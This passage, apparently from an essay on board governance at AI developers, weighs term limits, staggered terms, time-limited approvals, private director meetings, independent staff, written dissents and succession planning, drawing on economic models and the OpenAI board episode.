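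Donaldson and colleagues acknowledge that a director may still care about a company's policies after leaving the board. This is a serious weakness of term limits at an AI developer, because a director who fears that AI will cause a catastrophe won't stop worrying when her term ends. A limit would therefore have the least effect on the directors with the strongest convictions. It would also remove directors just as they had learned enough to question the engineers.

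Staggered terms, under which only some seats come up for election each year, are harder to judge. In 2018 the three economists advised against them in *Deadlock on the Board*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, because shareholders who want to avoid deadlock may keep electing people who will get along with the biased directors already there. They are more favourable in their published paper, where they find that a mix of long and short terms can help when some policies last longer than others. Anthropic plans to introduce staggered terms after most of its founders leave, so it may be relying on a device whose effect on deadlock is uncertain.

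Putting the time limit on the decision may work better. Omar and Ruth both did well when A expired after one meeting, and the published paper predicts less deadlock over short-lived policies. A board could approve a model for 500 companies for three months and require another vote before anyone else gets access. A director with doubts would give up less by agreeing. But the board would have to keep reopening old arguments, and customers couldn't plan ahead. Directors might also come to prefer temporary measures even when a lasting one would be better.

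### Private meetings and independent advice

Directors may hesitate to criticise a chief executive who is in the room. This may be partly why the Israeli board gave way over its chief executive's budget. Regular meetings without managers would let directors find out whether others share their doubts. The New York Stock Exchange already requires listed companies to hold such meetings, so they should be easy to adopt. Their effect is hard to measure, though, because there are few similar companies without them.

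Directors who meet privately can become a faction. Delaware law generally expects all directors to deliberate together, and Laster and Zeberkiewicz (2014) caution majorities to think carefully before they exclude a director from fundamental decisions. Private meetings are safer if they take place on a fixed schedule, whether or not anything is wrong, because a chief executive who learns of one only during a crisis will assume the worst and will usually be right. It also helps if the directors bring their concerns back to the full board before voting.

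Giving directors their own staff and advisers makes them better informed. Judging by the numbers from Ljungqvist and Raff's model, this could matter more than who the directors are. If a small staff raised the accuracy of the free report from 60% to 80%, even directors with strong leanings would follow it. All three boards would then behave alike, and the company would be worth about 8.7 under any of them.

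The directors would also do less research themselves, and each one's chance of finding the answer would fall to 20%. A smaller improvement in the report could therefore backfire. If the report were right 71% of the time, the divided board would stop deadlocking, but the company's expected value would fall from 8.6 to 8.4 because the loss of the directors' own research would outweigh the better report. This result comes from one set of invented numbers, but it is a good reason to hire staff whose reports are clearly better than the existing briefings. Such people are expensive, and the chief executive may tell the board less if every conversation leads to an inquiry.

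### Dissent in writing

A board could let an outvoted director file a short statement of her reasons and require the majority to answer it. Unanimous votes often conceal disagreement, and a written dissent would preserve what the minority knew. It would also make strategic blocking harder. A director who opposes one proposal because she wants a different one later would have to admit this or invent another objection, which her colleagues could challenge. If she also had to name the evidence that would change her mind, they could look for it.

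China's disclosure rules provide the best evidence that recorded dissent has consequences for companies and for the directors who object. In the United States, companies must disclose when a director resigns over a dispute, and 166 directors publicly resigned over one between 2004 and 2006, but resigning removes the dissenter from the board.

An AI developer should probably not publish every dissent immediately, because directors would write for journalists and lawyers, and some dissents would reveal security weaknesses. The company could instead send dissents at once to its trust or nonprofit parent and publish edited versions after two or three years. Even then, directors may find it harder to abandon a position they have defended in writing. Writing a dissent should also remain voluntary, since the experiments on devil's advocates suggest that people take sincere objections more seriously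 than assigned ones.

### A successor before a dismissal

A board that dismisses a chief executive with no successor ready leaves the company without a clear leader when it most needs one. OpenAI's board appointed two interim chief executives in three days. Donaldson and colleagues cite studies that associate interim chief executives with poor performance, although companies in trouble are more likely to need one.

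They also suspect that some directors like a weak interim leader because that person will be easy to replace with their own favourite. A board can reduce this temptation by agreeing on an emergency successor once a year, before anyone knows when a vacancy will arise or which faction it will help. The directors should ask that person whether they would take the job and when they would refuse it. The board also needs a draft explanation for staff and a list of the investors and suppliers to call first.

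A rule that requires the board to choose a permanent successor before dismissing a chief executive could create the deadlock it was meant to prevent. Suppose four of seven directors want to dismiss a chief executive who has lied to them, but two of the four want to promote the head of research and the other two want an outsider. Under that rule, the chief executive stays. The succession plan should therefore require only a willing interim leader and set a date by which the board must choose a permanent one. The plan will still be difficult to keep secret, because the best candidate probably works for the person the board may dismiss.
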